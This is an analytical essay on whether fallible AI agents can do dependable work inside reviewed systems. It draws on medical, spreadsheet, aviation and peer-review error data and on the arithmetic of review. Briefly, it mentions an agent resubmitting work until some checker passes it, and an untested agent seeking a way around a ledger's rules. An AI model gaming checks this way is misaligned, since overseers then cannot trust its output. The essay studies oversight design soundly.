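# Reliability as a property of organisations and systems rather than of individual AI models

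## Reliability of a worker and reliability of a system

Reliability is the probability that a worker, machine or organisation does what the job requires under stated conditions. A system can be much more or less reliable than its parts. Nurses and pilots routinely make mistakes, but many do no damage, partly because other people, procedures and instruments stop them from affecting the patient or passenger. Engineers and organisation theorists now ask whether a language model that errs often could likewise do dependable work within a system that catches its errors.

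### Errors, failures and the system around them

An error is a wrong action or output by a person or an agent, whether or not it does harm. A failure is an error that the system does not correct and that affects the result. The system is sociotechnical, meaning that it consists of the people, machines, rules and responsibilities that together produce the result.

Drug treatment in a hospital shows the difference. A doctor writes the order, a pharmacist dispenses the drug and a nurse gives it. Suppose the doctor writes one gram of lorazepam, a sedative, but means one milligram. If the pharmacist or the nurse queries the order, the hospital has not failed, even though the doctor's order was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

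For *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995) followed 11 units of two Boston hospitals for six months and traced 334 errors that had injured a patient or could have done so. Doctors made 130 of these when ordering drugs. Nurses caught 55 and pharmacists eight, another 26 went uncaught without injuring anyone, and 41 caused injury. The detection rate, or share of errors caught, was therefore 48% for ordering. It was under 2% for errors in giving the drug, where colleagues caught two out of 126. The nurse at the bedside is the last person in the chain, and usually nobody checks after her. Both rates include only errors that staff reported or that investigators found in the charts.

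These hospitals were still far from error-free with three professions working in series. The companion paper on the same patients, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), reports 6.5 drug injuries per 100 admissions, 28% of them judged preventable, or nearly two preventable injuries per 100 admissions.

Discussing AI requires three more terms. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a search engine or a company's booking system. The harness is the software that runs the agent and gives it those tools. Scaffolding is the review, procedures, redundancy and accountability placed around a worker or agent. Engineers often use "scaffolding" to mean the harness, which blurs an important distinction. A harness can include some scaffolding, such as a test that runs automatically on every piece of code the agent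 writes. But a harness can also give an agent twenty tools without any checks, and some scaffolding isn't software, such as a manager who signs off the agent's work.

### Capability and safety are different things

Capability is what a system can do at its best. An agent that completes a task on one attempt in five is capable of it, but few employers would call it reliable. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) describes output that varies considerably even when the prompt and environment stay the same, and benchmarks that test models in idealised conditions without measuring consistency over long tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how agents fail, documents real improvement but concludes that progress on existing benchmarks does not by itself show that the underlying failures have been resolved. Researchers at Princeton have directly measured this capability-reliability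 gap.

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) recommends measuring a model's reliability by recording each of its contributions before any other component acts on it. If a reviewer repairs half of a model's faulty reports, anyone who grades only the finished reports will credit the model with the reviewer's work. A company's success rate for "its agent" may well include such repairs, in which case it would not carry over to a firm without the reviewer.

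Safety is a different property from reliability. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines it in *Engineering a Safer World* as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander. When its landing legs deployed during descent, they generated spurious signals, as expected. Following its specification, the onboard software interpreted these signals as touchdown and shut off the descent engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had each met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact. A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe. For example, a chemical plant may make its product without interruption while poisoning the neighbourhood.

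Conversely, an operator who ignores a written procedure is unreliable by definition, but sometimes prevents an accident by doing so. Leveson also says a system with unreliable parts can be safe if its design keeps a part's failure from creating a hazard. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to employ error-prone agents, but it depends on someone having identified the hazards.

In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson writes that virtually all the software-related accidents she has examined over 40 years came from unsafe requirements, and none from faulty implementation of correct and complete ones. Reviews and tests check work against a requirement, so if the requirement is wrong, careful work passes and the accident happens anyway. A second programmer who checked the lander's code against its specification would have approved it. So even if scaffolding makes agents reliable,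 it may not make them safe.

### The argument in five premises

The case for dependable work from undependable models runs as follows.

1. Individual people err often.
2. Organisations fail much less often than their members err.
3. Scaffolding explains most of the difference.
4. The errors of AI agents are of a rate and kind that scaffolding can catch.
5. Such scaffolding is affordable at scale.

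If all five hold, unreliable models need not hold back the adoption of AI for long.

A simple formula shows where the argument is vulnerable. Let *p* be the share of tasks on which a worker errs, *d* the detection rate of all the checks together, and *h* the share of uncaught errors that affect the result. Assuming at most one error per task, the system fails on a share *p* × (1 − *d*) × *h* of its tasks. Organisations can fail much less often than their members err because scaffolding makes *d* high. They can also do so because *h* is low, since most errors may not matter much.

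Hospital data suggest that harmlessness deserves a good part of the credit. *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events* (1995) covers 10,070 drug orders on three medical units, with 530 errors, of which five injured a patient. Errors outnumbered injuries by about a hundred to one, which looks like a triumph of checking. But the investigators found only 35 further events that could have caused injury and did not. At most about 40 of the 530 errors, then, were dangerous at all, and more than half of the 530 involved a missing dose. Checks and luck between them account for the fall from 40 to five; the larger fall, from 530 to 40, reflects the mildness of the errors. (Injury is a lenient test of failure, since a patient who misses a dose has still not had the treatment that the doctor ordered.)

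A firm that replaces a clerk with an agent can keep the clerk's reviewer, and so perhaps keep *d*. But *h* may change, because it depends on which errors the agent makes. An agent that makes errors as often as the clerk but sometimes deletes the customer's account would produce more failures under the same checks. The fourth premise therefore has to cover the kind of error as well as the rate.

The conclusion also includes the words "for long", a claim about time that none of the premises supports. Scaffolding that works and is affordable could still take years to build, industry by industry. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, and a reader could accept all five premises and still agree with them.

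### The case that advocates make for AI

The fullest academic statement is a preprint of December 2025. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, start from the observation that high-functioning organisations already face the problem of getting good results from limited members, and that organisation science has studied how they manage it. They call an organising principle *H* constructive if a system *S* performs better with it than with a baseline principle *H*₀, on average over a set of tasks *T*:

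E*_T*[*R*(*S*; *H*)] > E*_T*[*R*(*S*; *H*₀)]

where *R* is whatever measure of performance the designer has chosen. The inequality defines success, and the paper reports no experiment that tests a principle against it.

Xian and colleagues are optimistic mainly because failed runs by agents show the same faults again and again. Engineers can trace recurring faults to their origins and devise countermeasures, much as a manager redesigns a routine that keeps going wrong. For the countermeasures, they turn to research on "high-reliability organisations", which work in dangerous conditions with few accidents. This research credits such organisations with five habits: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience and deference to expertise. Xian and colleagues translate each habit into a rule for agents that write code. A program earns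 the largest reward for running from start to finish, and the code must be executed before any change is accepted. Several agents debate the critical passages, a separate agent looks for bugs, and a subordinate agent may refuse an unsafe instruction from the agent in charge.

Xian and colleagues do not think that engineers can copy a company's organisation chart. Agents keep to their assigned roles inconsistently over long exchanges, they lack the developmental history that shaped human social behaviour, and their incentives come from a reward function rather than an employment contract. The principles therefore have to be "machine-compatible". Xian and colleagues also warn that monitoring takes more resources as the system grows, and that debate among agents improves results up to a point and then makes them worse. They concede that the high-reliability habits require every agent to look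 out for failures, so each agent has to be more capable. This last concession seems to me the most important, because it means that a system's structure cannot fully substitute for the quality of its agents.

The evidence behind the five habits is disputed. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that the original studies looked at fairly simple, loosely coupled operations, such as air traffic control and peacetime aircraft carriers. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters, and the staff have nearly complete technical knowledge of their work. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. They are concerned with safety more than reliability, and plenty of office work is loosely coupled enough for the habits to help. Nearly complete technical knowledge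 is harder to come by, because nobody knows a language model that well. Xian and colleagues themselves describe agents' failure patterns as unconventional.

Practitioners make the same case with fewer reservations. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a system at the company Isotopes AI in which planners, executors and critics share a goal but have opposing incentives. Based on a survey of their own system's logs, they claim to achieve reliability "without acquiring perfect components", though this adds expense and delay. The essayist yondonfu, in *Supervising unreliable experts*, argues that much of the economy already depends on supervising fallible specialists through reporting lines, peer review and retrospectives. Yondonfu offers no data but usefully adds that supervisors must learn enough about the subject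 to ask good questions, or their decisions will suffer. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has also made a version of the argument.

Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, reports figures from a working system. One agent drafts a document, a second checks its claims against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources, a restriction the software enforces. Over 474 small tasks, the checking agent classed 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. The system completed 69% of its projects, after 4.3 rounds of revision on average and at a mean cost of $0.29 each. Waites presents these figures as observations, not as a controlled experiment. They all come from one family of models, and the 52% is the checking agent's own verdict. The paper, which the system drafted about itself, also needed sustained human direction and error correction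 across some 500 projects. The figures show that agents can return one another's work for revision at low cost, but they don't show how much of the final quality came from the structure and how much from Waites.

To separate a worker's reliability from the system's, an experiment has to change the workers while keeping the structure fixed, and change the structure while keeping the workers fixed. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) reports such an experiment in a simulated mining settlement, where a ledger checks every attempted act against the true state of the simulated world and accepts or refuses it. With the agents unchanged, adding one rule about the history of evidence cut accusations of innocent inhabitants from 44 to 4 in 107 sabotage verdicts. The experimenters then kept the ledger's enforcement unchanged while they disabled parts of the agents' machinery,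 reset agents mid-task, fed them lies and replaced them with a language model. Five guarantees held throughout, including that the ledger never accepted a false report of finished work.

Agents that trusted a lie still wasted roughly nine hundred actions per run. The ledger rejected all 5,455 of the resulting attempts, and they produced no useful work. The structure kept bad work out of the record, but the amount of good work depended on the agents. Full reliability requires both keeping bad work out and getting good work done. Marsden and colleagues also did not test a capable agent that looks for a way around the rules, and their ledger had direct access to the truth, which a reviewer of a legal memo or a sales forecast lacks.

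## Human error rates and how they compare with those of AI agents

The first two premises of the argument are that people err often and that organisations fail much less often than their members err. Researchers have counted errors in power stations, offices, clinics and cockpits for decades, and their counts are evidence about both premises. The counts also give the human error baseline, the measured rate at which people err on a task. Without this baseline, nobody can judge whether an AI agent is too unreliable to replace a person.

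### How engineers estimate human error

Engineers who assess the risk of a nuclear plant estimate the chance that an operator gets a step wrong, which they call a human error probability. The practice grew out of studies of aircraft weapons systems at Sandia National Laboratories in the 1950s. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describe the most widely used method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst divides a job into subtasks and looks up a nominal error probability for each in a set of tables. The analyst then multiplies this figure to allow for stress, the type of task and the operator's experience, and adjusts it again if success or failure on one step affects the next. Adding up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure gives the probability of failure for the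 whole job.

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reproduces the THERP multipliers for the effects of stress and experience on error rates. Moderately high stress doubles the error rate of a skilled operator following a written procedure. A novice diagnosing a changing situation under the same stress errs at ten times the nominal rate. Very low stress also doubles the error rate.

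Dependence between steps can matter even more. Suppose an operator has a 0.6% chance of setting a valve wrongly and then checks her own work, with a 0.6% chance of missing a mistake. If the steps are independent, the valve is left wrongly set about four times in 100,000. Under high dependence, as THERP defines it, someone who makes the first error makes the second about half the time. The valve is then left wrongly set about three times in 1,000, more than 80 times as often.

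As for typical values, a simplified descendant of THERP called SPAR-H starts from one error in 1,000 for an action, such as restoring a failed pump, and one in 100 for a diagnosis, such as deciding whether to start the pump. A rival method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), covers a wider range of work. The analyst picks the nearest of nine generic types of task, each with its own nominal probability. Six of them are:

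| Type of task | Nominal chance of error |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 55% |
| Complex task that needs a high level of understanding and skill | 16% |
| Fairly routine task, done fast or with little attention | 9% |
| Routine, well-practised, fast task that needs little skill | 2% |
| Changing the state of a system by following a procedure, with some checking | 0.3% |
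| Familiar, well-designed task that the worker does several times an hour | 0.04% |

The analyst then allows for conditions that make errors more likely:

P(error) = *r* × [(*E*₁ − 1) × *p*₁ + 1] × [(*E*₂ − 1) × *p*₂ + 1] × …

Here *r* is the nominal probability of error, each *E* is the maximum multiplier for a condition, and each *p* is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how fully that condition applies. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives maximum multipliers of about 17 for unfamiliarity and 11 for time pressure. If an operator is following a procedure (*r* = 0.003) with half the maximum time pressure and a quarter of the maximum unfamiliarity, time pressure multiplies the chance of error by 6 and unfamiliarity by 5, raising it from 0.3% to 9%. People are also about 2.4 times as likely to err at three in the morning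 as at four in the afternoon.

These figures are less certain than they look. THERP's data came from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, and its developers supplemented them with expert estimates. Kelly and Boring warn that experts in a subject may be poor at estimating probabilities and often disagree. Bell and Williams assessed some 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources to test HEART's multipliers, but only 180 papers met their standard. They judge 32 of the 38 original conditions fit for purpose, in some cases only because they found no new evidence against them. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) says that any such probability is at most a best estimate, and that the real value of the analysis often lies in understanding the task. Direct counts of human errors are a better baseline for judging an AI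 agent.

### What people get wrong when someone counts

Panko collects error rates for office work. People usually make mistakes in 1% to 5% of simple but non-trivial actions, such as writing, calculating or programming. In four large industrial datasets covering about 10,000 code inspections, programmers got 1.9% to 3.7% of their lines wrong. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone to build spreadsheets got 3.9% of the cells wrong.

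Even a low error rate makes a wrong result likely when many steps depend on one another. If a worker gets a share *e* of spreadsheet cells wrong and the final figure depends on *n* cells, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At 3.9% per cell, this is 63% for 25 cells and 98% for 100. The same calculation applies to AI agents. In *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* (September 2026), Shivam relays a remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that even a model with 99% accuracy accumulates errors when a system uses it to plan many steps ahead. Over 100 independent steps with no corrections, such a model would make at least one error in 63% of runs.

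The first premise therefore looks safe for ordinary office work. The second does not hold everywhere, and spreadsheets are an exception. Panko reports that inspectors found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets in real use, which they examined intensively, usually for several days each. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) reports that an average of 5.2% of cells were wrong in 43 working spreadsheets from a largely similar collection. Most of these spreadsheets came from companies, where employees had managers and colleagues and the company had a reputation to protect, yet the error rate was no better than the laboratory figure for people working alone.

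Panko's explanation is that few firms test spreadsheets seriously, because developers notice few of their own errors and so trust their work. If he is right, spreadsheets support the third premise, that scaffolding explains most of the gap in reliability between organisations and their members, because the gap disappears when the scaffolding is missing. The evidence calls for caution, since firms may send auditors the spreadsheets that already worry them, and a wrong cell may not change anyone's decision.

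Experiments in which several people build one spreadsheet also suggest that error rates depend on how the work is organised. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) lists results from two such experiments by Panko and Halverson. In the first, students working alone got 5.6% of cells wrong, pairs 3.8% and groups of four 1.9%. In the second, the rate fell from 4.6% for individuals to 1.0% for groups of three, and the share of spreadsheets with any error fell from 86% to 27%. The groups of four produced only 11 spreadsheets and the groups of three only 15, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Experience seemed to help less. Panko and Sprague found no significant difference between undergraduates, business students new to spreadsheets and business students with at least 250 hours of practice. But the practised group had only 17 members and the lowest error rate, so a benefit could have gone undetected.

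Medicine uses a different unit. Hardeep Singh and colleagues combined data from three large observational studies, extrapolated to the adult population, and estimated the rate of diagnostic error in American outpatient care at 5.08%, or about 12 million adults a year, as *Factors and impact of physicians’ diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan* reports. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a review of patient records in 21 English practices, uses an established definition of diagnostic error as a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis on the evidence available.

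Singh's 5% and Panko's 3.9% measure different things. Panko's figure is the share of all cells that are wrong, while Singh's is the share of adults who experience an error in a year, whether they see several doctors in that time or none. In diagnosis too, harm is much rarer than error. *Missed diagnostic opportunities and English general practice* cites estimates that diagnostic errors cause harm in 0.1% of primary care diagnoses, while the overall error rate may be as high as 15%.

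Airlines offer the clearest view of both errors and failures. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary scheduled flights and records the crew's errors and how they handle them. The airline promises not to use the notes against the pilots, because crews who fear punishment would change their behaviour in front of the observer. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the method in the 1990s. Their audits found at least one crew error on most flights, and typically two or three.

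Before the pandemic, commercial airlines flew about 40 million flights a year and had only a handful of fatal crashes. At two errors per flight and, say, five fatal crashes a year, crews made about 16 million errors for every fatal crash, so the second premise holds for airlines by a wide margin.

The margin is partly due to how LOSA defines error. It counts any departure from what the crew intended or the airline expects, including a skipped checklist item on a flight where nothing else goes wrong. The observers also saw crews miss or ignore many errors, most of which had no consequences. Part of the margin therefore exists because many errors are harmless, as with the medication orders in Boston, and Kelly and Boring say the same of human error in general.

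### Whether people are reliable by themselves

*Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are far more reliable than deep-learning models at some tasks. American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one decision in ten billion is fatal. The post estimates that this is about five orders of magnitude better than a very good deep-learning model. A similar calculation for pilots gives one fatal mistake in a billion chances to crash. Cosmetic surgeons, with one death in 300,000 operations and perhaps 200 chances to kill the patient in each, are 99.999998% reliable. On this view, an AI system needs many more "nines" of reliability before it can take over such work, and each nine takes roughly as much engineering as the last.

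The post presents its figures as rough estimates, and they depend heavily on what is counted. Counting one decision per mile instead of 100 makes drivers look a hundred times less reliable. Counting crashes instead of deaths has an even larger effect, since American police record roughly one crash for every half a million miles driven.

A deeper problem is that the post divides deaths by decisions, so it measures failures. In the notation introduced earlier, it estimates *p* × (1 − *d*) × *h* and treats the result as *p*. Readers of the post made the same point. One replied that drivers make many wrong decisions and correct most of them with the next decision. Others credited the engineers who designed the roads and vehicles, and pointed out that surgery was much deadlier before tools, procedures and training gradually improved.

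Another reader described tests of cars with joysticks, in which drivers steered more precisely than with a wheel but crashed more, because they could give an extreme input by accident. If the account is right, drivers' reliability depends partly on the steering wheel. Jobs that people could not do safely have also either disappeared or changed until they could.

This reply explains where the reliability comes from, but it does not refute the post's practical conclusion. Even if people are dependable only within roads, procedures and training built for them, they remain the more reliable choice, and employers should keep them, if an AI system cannot use these supports, as one commenter argued. A rumble strip wakes a driver who has dozed off, but it would not have helped the Tesla that drove under a white lorry in Florida in 2016 after its software failed to distinguish the trailer from a bright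 sky. Whether the conclusion holds therefore depends on the fourth premise, about the rate and kind of AI errors.

Individual drivers also deserve some of the credit, because they do much of the correcting on the road themselves. For example, a driver who sees something puzzling slows down before knowing what it is. The post is therefore right that people bring something valuable to the job, although its calculation cannot separate their contribution from that of highway engineers.

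### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison between a person and an agent requires the same task, tools and time for both. In 2024, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared agents with human experts on RE-Bench, its set of research-engineering tasks. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts narrowly led, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now obsolete, but the results show that which side scores higher can depend on the time limit.

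Comparing humans with AI agents also requires using the same definition of error for both. In one spreadsheet experiment that Panko cites, 44% of the spreadsheets contained errors if the researchers ignored omissions and 63% if they counted them. In another study, of 50 working spreadsheets, each mistake affected about ten cells on average, so a count of wrong cells can be ten times a count of mistakes. The comparison must also account for severity, because the side that errs less often may still do more damage.

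Finally, a fair comparison measures humans and agents at the same stage of the work. Suppose a clerk gets 4% of invoices wrong and a supervisor catches three-quarters of the errors, so that 1% leave the office wrong. An agent with no supervisor gets 3% wrong. That is three times the error rate of the clerk and supervisor together, but the difference is almost no guide to the agent's own reliability, because only the clerk's work was reviewed. Before review, the agent makes fewer errors than the clerk. If the supervisor also caught three-quarters of the agent's errors, 0.75% of its invoices would leave the office wrong. She might catch a different share, however, because agents make different kinds of error.

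METR's work with human "baseliners" meets these conditions better than most. METR pays skilled people to attempt the same software tasks as the agents, in nearly the same setting, and scores both before any colleague corrects the work. The people often fail. In RE-Bench, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, scoring above zero in 82% of them and matching or beating a strong reference solution in only 24%.

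METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, can obscure these failures. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. METR usually bases a task's length only on the human attempts that succeeded, so readers may wrongly assume that people always complete the longer tasks. However, the baseliners' results may understate what an employee can do, because baseliners lack the background knowledge that someone in the job would have.

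OpenAI's GDPval test (2025) uses tasks closer to ordinary professional work. Models produce documents typical of 44 occupations, such as a legal brief or a care plan, and experts compare them with a professional's version without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model won or tied just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

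A win rate doesn't measure how often either side makes mistakes, though, because an expert may prefer a well-organised document with a wrong figure in it to an accurate but muddled one. OpenAI's experts classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that includes recommending fraud, but OpenAI gave no matching figure for the professionals, so nobody can tell from this whether 3% is unusual. The comparison may also favour the professionals. Reviewers went over each task several times before it entered the test, which probably gave the professionals a chance to correct some slips, while the model had one attempt and could not ask questions.

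Driving has data on actual harm. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. By its own analysis, its cars had about 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 90% fewer with serious injuries. Comparing crashes with injuries is fairer than comparing all crashes, because Waymo has to report minor scrapes that human drivers never mention to the police. Deaths were still too few to compare, since human driving at the average American rate would have caused only one or two over that distance.

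Waymo's record makes part of the 2022 post out of date, because the post used self-driving cars as its main example of a technology stuck short of human reliability. The system that outperforms human drivers combines several models with detailed maps, a restricted service area, and remote staff who give guidance when the software cannot resolve a situation. Human drivers also have assistance, such as automatic braking, so comparing crash rates means comparing two whole systems. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, but it does not show how often the driving software errs by itself.

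The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or texting. Some readers of the 2022 post thought the standard should be an attentive, rested driver. Others answered that it should be the average driver, or more exactly the average among the drivers the cars replace. A robotaxi has a harder standard to meet if it replaces a professional driver than if it replaces a drunk one.

The least detailed of the current comparisons comes from Meta. Its agent Muse can phone American businesses to book appointments or ask for quotes, and in 2026 the company tested a "human concierge", in which trained contractors made some of the calls instead. Shivam, relaying a Reuters report on internal Meta posts, gives the human callers a success rate of 95% to 98% and says only that the rate for AI-only calls was lower, so the size of the gap is unknown.

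The agent and the contractors did not have quite the same task. One Meta employee reported that an insurance company repeatedly hung up when it recognised an AI caller. Such a call is a failure for the customer, who still has no appointment, but the agent may have made no error. The contractors also took on calls that Muse could not complete, so their calls may have been harder. If so, the human advantage is larger than the two success rates suggest.

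A success rate also omits problems on calls that achieve their purpose. Another Meta employee reported that a contractor made a racist reference while speaking to an internet and cable provider. The 2022 post had estimated from news stories about McDonald's that service workers abuse customers in this way about once in 2.5 billion encounters, assuming that one incident in ten reaches the news. The contractor's remark, made during a company's internal trial, suggests that the true share may be much lower, and that human workers seem more reliable to people who rely on news reports than to someone listening to the calls.

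Perplexity has acknowledged that people occasionally help its shopping agent, which places orders with online retailers, to complete a purchase. It has not disclosed how often, so outsiders cannot tell how many orders the agent would have completed alone. Google gave figures in 2019 for Duplex, an earlier system that telephoned restaurants. People began roughly a quarter of the calls and had to intervene in 15% of those the software began. The software therefore handled about 64% of all calls from start to finish, a share that nobody could have worked out from the restaurants' reservations alone.

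## Review: what a second look catches

A manager who reviews an agent's report before release can mistakenly pass a faulty one or send back a sound one. The detection rate measures how well she avoids the first mistake. The false rejection rate measures how often she makes the second, as the share of correct work that a check sends back. These two rates and the agent's error rate determine the residual error rate, which is the share of released work that is still wrong after all checks.

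### The arithmetic of one reviewer

Let *e* be the share of work that is wrong before review, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false rejection rate. Of all the work, the reviewer passes a share *e*(1 − *d*) that is wrong and a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) that is right. If the firm withholds whatever she rejects, it releases only these two portions, so

residual error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

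Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports and gets 10% of them wrong, and the reviewer has a detection rate of 70% and a false rejection rate of 5%. She catches 70 of the 100 faulty reports and passes 30. She also sends back 45 of the 900 sound ones and passes 855. The firm releases 885 reports, of which 30, or 3.4%, are wrong. She sends back 115, or 11.5% of the total, and about two fifths of those were sound.

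Few firms just discard rejected work. If the agent rewrites each rejected report from scratch, with the same 10% chance of error, and the reviewer checks the new version, 3.4% of released reports are still wrong, and the agent needs about 1,130 attempts to produce the firm's 1,000 reports. If the reviewer instead corrects the faults she finds, without making mistakes, the error rate is 3.0%.

Dividing the wrong portion by the right portion gives the odds that a released report is wrong:

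odds after review = odds before review × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)

In the example, review cuts the odds to about a third, from 1 to 9 to 1 to 28.5. A reviewer who rejects half of everything at random has a detection rate of 50%, but her false rejection rate is also 50%, so the odds don't change. A detection rate is therefore little use for judging a check without the false rejection rate.

The same reviewer has a very different day depending on whose work she reads:

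| Work wrong before review | Released work that is wrong | Work sent back | Sent-back work that was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 5.7% | 88% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 11.5% | 39% |
| 50% | 24% | 37.5% | 7% |

If an agent is wrong half the time, a quarter of the work the firm releases is still wrong after one competent person reviews it. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, the released work is very good, but nearly nine in ten of the reviewer's objections are mistaken. Her colleagues may well stop listening to her, and she may stop looking for errors. The table holds *d* and *f* constant, but they vary with real reviewers.

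### How many people have to say yes

A firm with two reviewers must also decide what happens when they disagree. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the general form of this problem in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They treat an organisation as an arrangement of fallible judges, who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They compare a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, with a "polyarchy", in which any one of several people can approve a project.

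Suppose *n* reviewers judge independently, each rejecting wrong work with probability *d* and correct work with probability *f*. If all of them must approve, wrong work gets through with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ and correct work with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Both probabilities fall as *n* grows, so the firm lets through fewer errors but blocks more good work. If one approval is enough, the firm blocks a piece only when everyone rejects it, so wrong work gets through with probability 1 − *d*ⁿ and correct work with probability 1 − *f*ⁿ. Both of these rise with *n*.

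With the rates from the example, and assuming that nobody reads a report once the outcome is settled, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Wrong work let through | Correct work blocked | Released work that is wrong | Readings per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 5% | 3.4% | 1,000 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 9% | 9.75% | 1.1% | 1,885 |
| Two reviewers, one approval is enough | 51% | 0.25% | 5.4% | 1,115 |
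| Three reviewers, two must approve | 22% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 2,128 |

The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A hospital pharmacy should usually require both approvals, because a delayed drug tends to do less harm than a wrong one. A publisher of novels might do better to require only one editor's approval, since rejecting a bestseller loses far more money than publishing a dud. The committee of three makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the single reviewer, but requires more than twice the reading. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out the best size of a committee, and the best level of consensus within it, when each evaluation has a cost. All four rows of the table assume independent judgement, so reviewers who share a blind spot add less protection than it suggests.

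A firm can also end up with the lenient rule by accident. A bad paper with a one in ten chance of passing any single review has a 41% chance of being accepted if its author can submit it to up to five places. An agent that resubmits its work until some checker passes it has the same advantage.

### How well people check one another

The reviewer who catches 70% of errors is hypothetical. Measured detection rates for real reviewers vary a good deal, partly because researchers do not always know how many errors there were to find.

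Software engineering has the most encouraging figures. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Michael Fagan proposed formal inspections in which each participant has a defined role and the team classifies the errors it finds, so that programmers learn to make fewer of them. According to Yoakum's summary in *Inspect Code* (2019), inspection can account for up to 82% of all errors found in a piece of software. It takes about 15% of development resources and lowers the total cost by 25% to 30%, because finding errors early saves work later.

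The 82% is a best-case share of the errors that somebody found. It leaves out any error that inspectors, testers and customers all missed, so the true detection rate must be lower. An article in Communications of the ACM describes a later method in which inspectors look for particular classes of error. They found more errors than inspectors using Fagan's method. According to the same article, inspectors may not need to meet at all. Bruce Hungerford surveyed the research and found that inspection meetings slowed projects by two weeks on average.

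Researchers can know how many errors there are to find by planting them. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) on the first paper, and 2.71 and 3.0 on the other two. Reviewers also differed widely from one another. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper and puts the number of reviewers per paper at 418 to 522.

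Reviewers who detect only about 30% of errors can still catch a bad paper, because one fatal flaw is reason enough to reject it, and a reviewer who has found one has little incentive to list the other eight errors. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted that the assignment of patients to treatments was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. The verdict matters most to a journal choosing among papers, but an employer who wants every error in a report corrected should worry about the 30% rate. Reviewers may do no better with naturally occurring faults. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

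Training barely helped reviewers. Those who had attended a workshop or worked through a teaching package found more errors at first, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a scientific publishing non-profit. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training and feedback and found no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, though the trials disagreed and the estimate was imprecise. ASAPbio also mentions that trained reviewers recommended rejection more often, but every paper in the test was bad, so the experiment could not measure whether they would also reject more good papers.

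Hospitals supply the clearest example of a second check that is usually done but rarely independent. In the Boston study described earlier, colleagues caught under 2% of the errors that nurses made in giving drugs. The obvious remedy is to have a second nurse check each dose. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses did one for about 94% of them. Only 36 of these checks, about 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for instance by stating the dose before the second nurse had worked it out.

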